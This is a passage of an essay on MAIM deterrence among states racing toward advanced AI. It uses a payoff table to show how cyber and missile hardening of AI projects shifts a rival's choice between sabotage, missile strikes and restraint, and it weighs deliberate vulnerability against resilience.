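MAIM can last only if AI projects remain easy enough to sabotage. The threat gives their owners a reason to make them more secure, and AI may help them do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a leading project could use so many AIs to find and repair flaws that even a well-funded state could not break in. Missiles would then be the only way to stop it.

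Suppose an attacker would gain 100 units by stopping a project. It would lose 10 units by launching a cyberattack, or 60 by launching a missile strike, because of the risk of war. The table shows the value of each choice to the attacker, with leaving the project alone counted as zero.

| The project's protection | Cyberattack | Missile strike | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (cyberattack works 80% of the time, missiles 95%) | 70 | 35 | Cyberattack |
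| Strong only against cyberattacks (5% and 95%) | −5 | 35 | Missile strike |
| Strong against both (5% and 50%) | −5 | −10 | Leave it alone |

Strong cyber defence without protection against missiles produces the most violent result. A project well protected against both cyber and missile attacks is safe from the attacker, but MAIM no longer restrains it. Moving from the first position to the second is also dangerous, because a rival that can see a developer building an underground data centre knows that a missile strike worth 35 units today will have a negative value once the work is complete.

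Even imperfect cyber defences could cause this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat also becomes unstable if only some states lose the ability to sabotage a project. If the United States could still disable a Chinese data centre but Russia could not, Russia would have to accept the project or consider a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They present this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, but effective cyber defence would make it more likely.

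One response is to keep projects vulnerable on purpose. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states could agree to concentrate their processors in a few places and leave them unhardened, even if the technology no longer required it. Barnett and Scher ask whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers", so that each state could be confident of stopping the others. Any leader would struggle to defend this at home, and a company that used AI to repair its software might unintentionally end the arrangement.

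If a rival hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation that its intentions were hostile. But the hardening might be defensive. The UAE wants to put data centres underground because Iran bombed the ones above ground, and a great power could have an equally defensive reason. A state that took the construction as proof of a bid for dominance might attack a government that was only trying to protect itself.

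RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of deliberate vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose discouraging conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If an attack could do little lasting harm, there would be less reason to launch one, and a government that was attacked would feel less pressure to retaliate quickly.

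Whether resilience would calm a rival probably depends on what it protects. If China expected its government and armed forces to survive an American lead in AI intact, it would have less reason to sabotage American projects. But if it still feared complete domination, an American project that could survive any cyberattack would give it a stronger reason to use missiles while they could still work.
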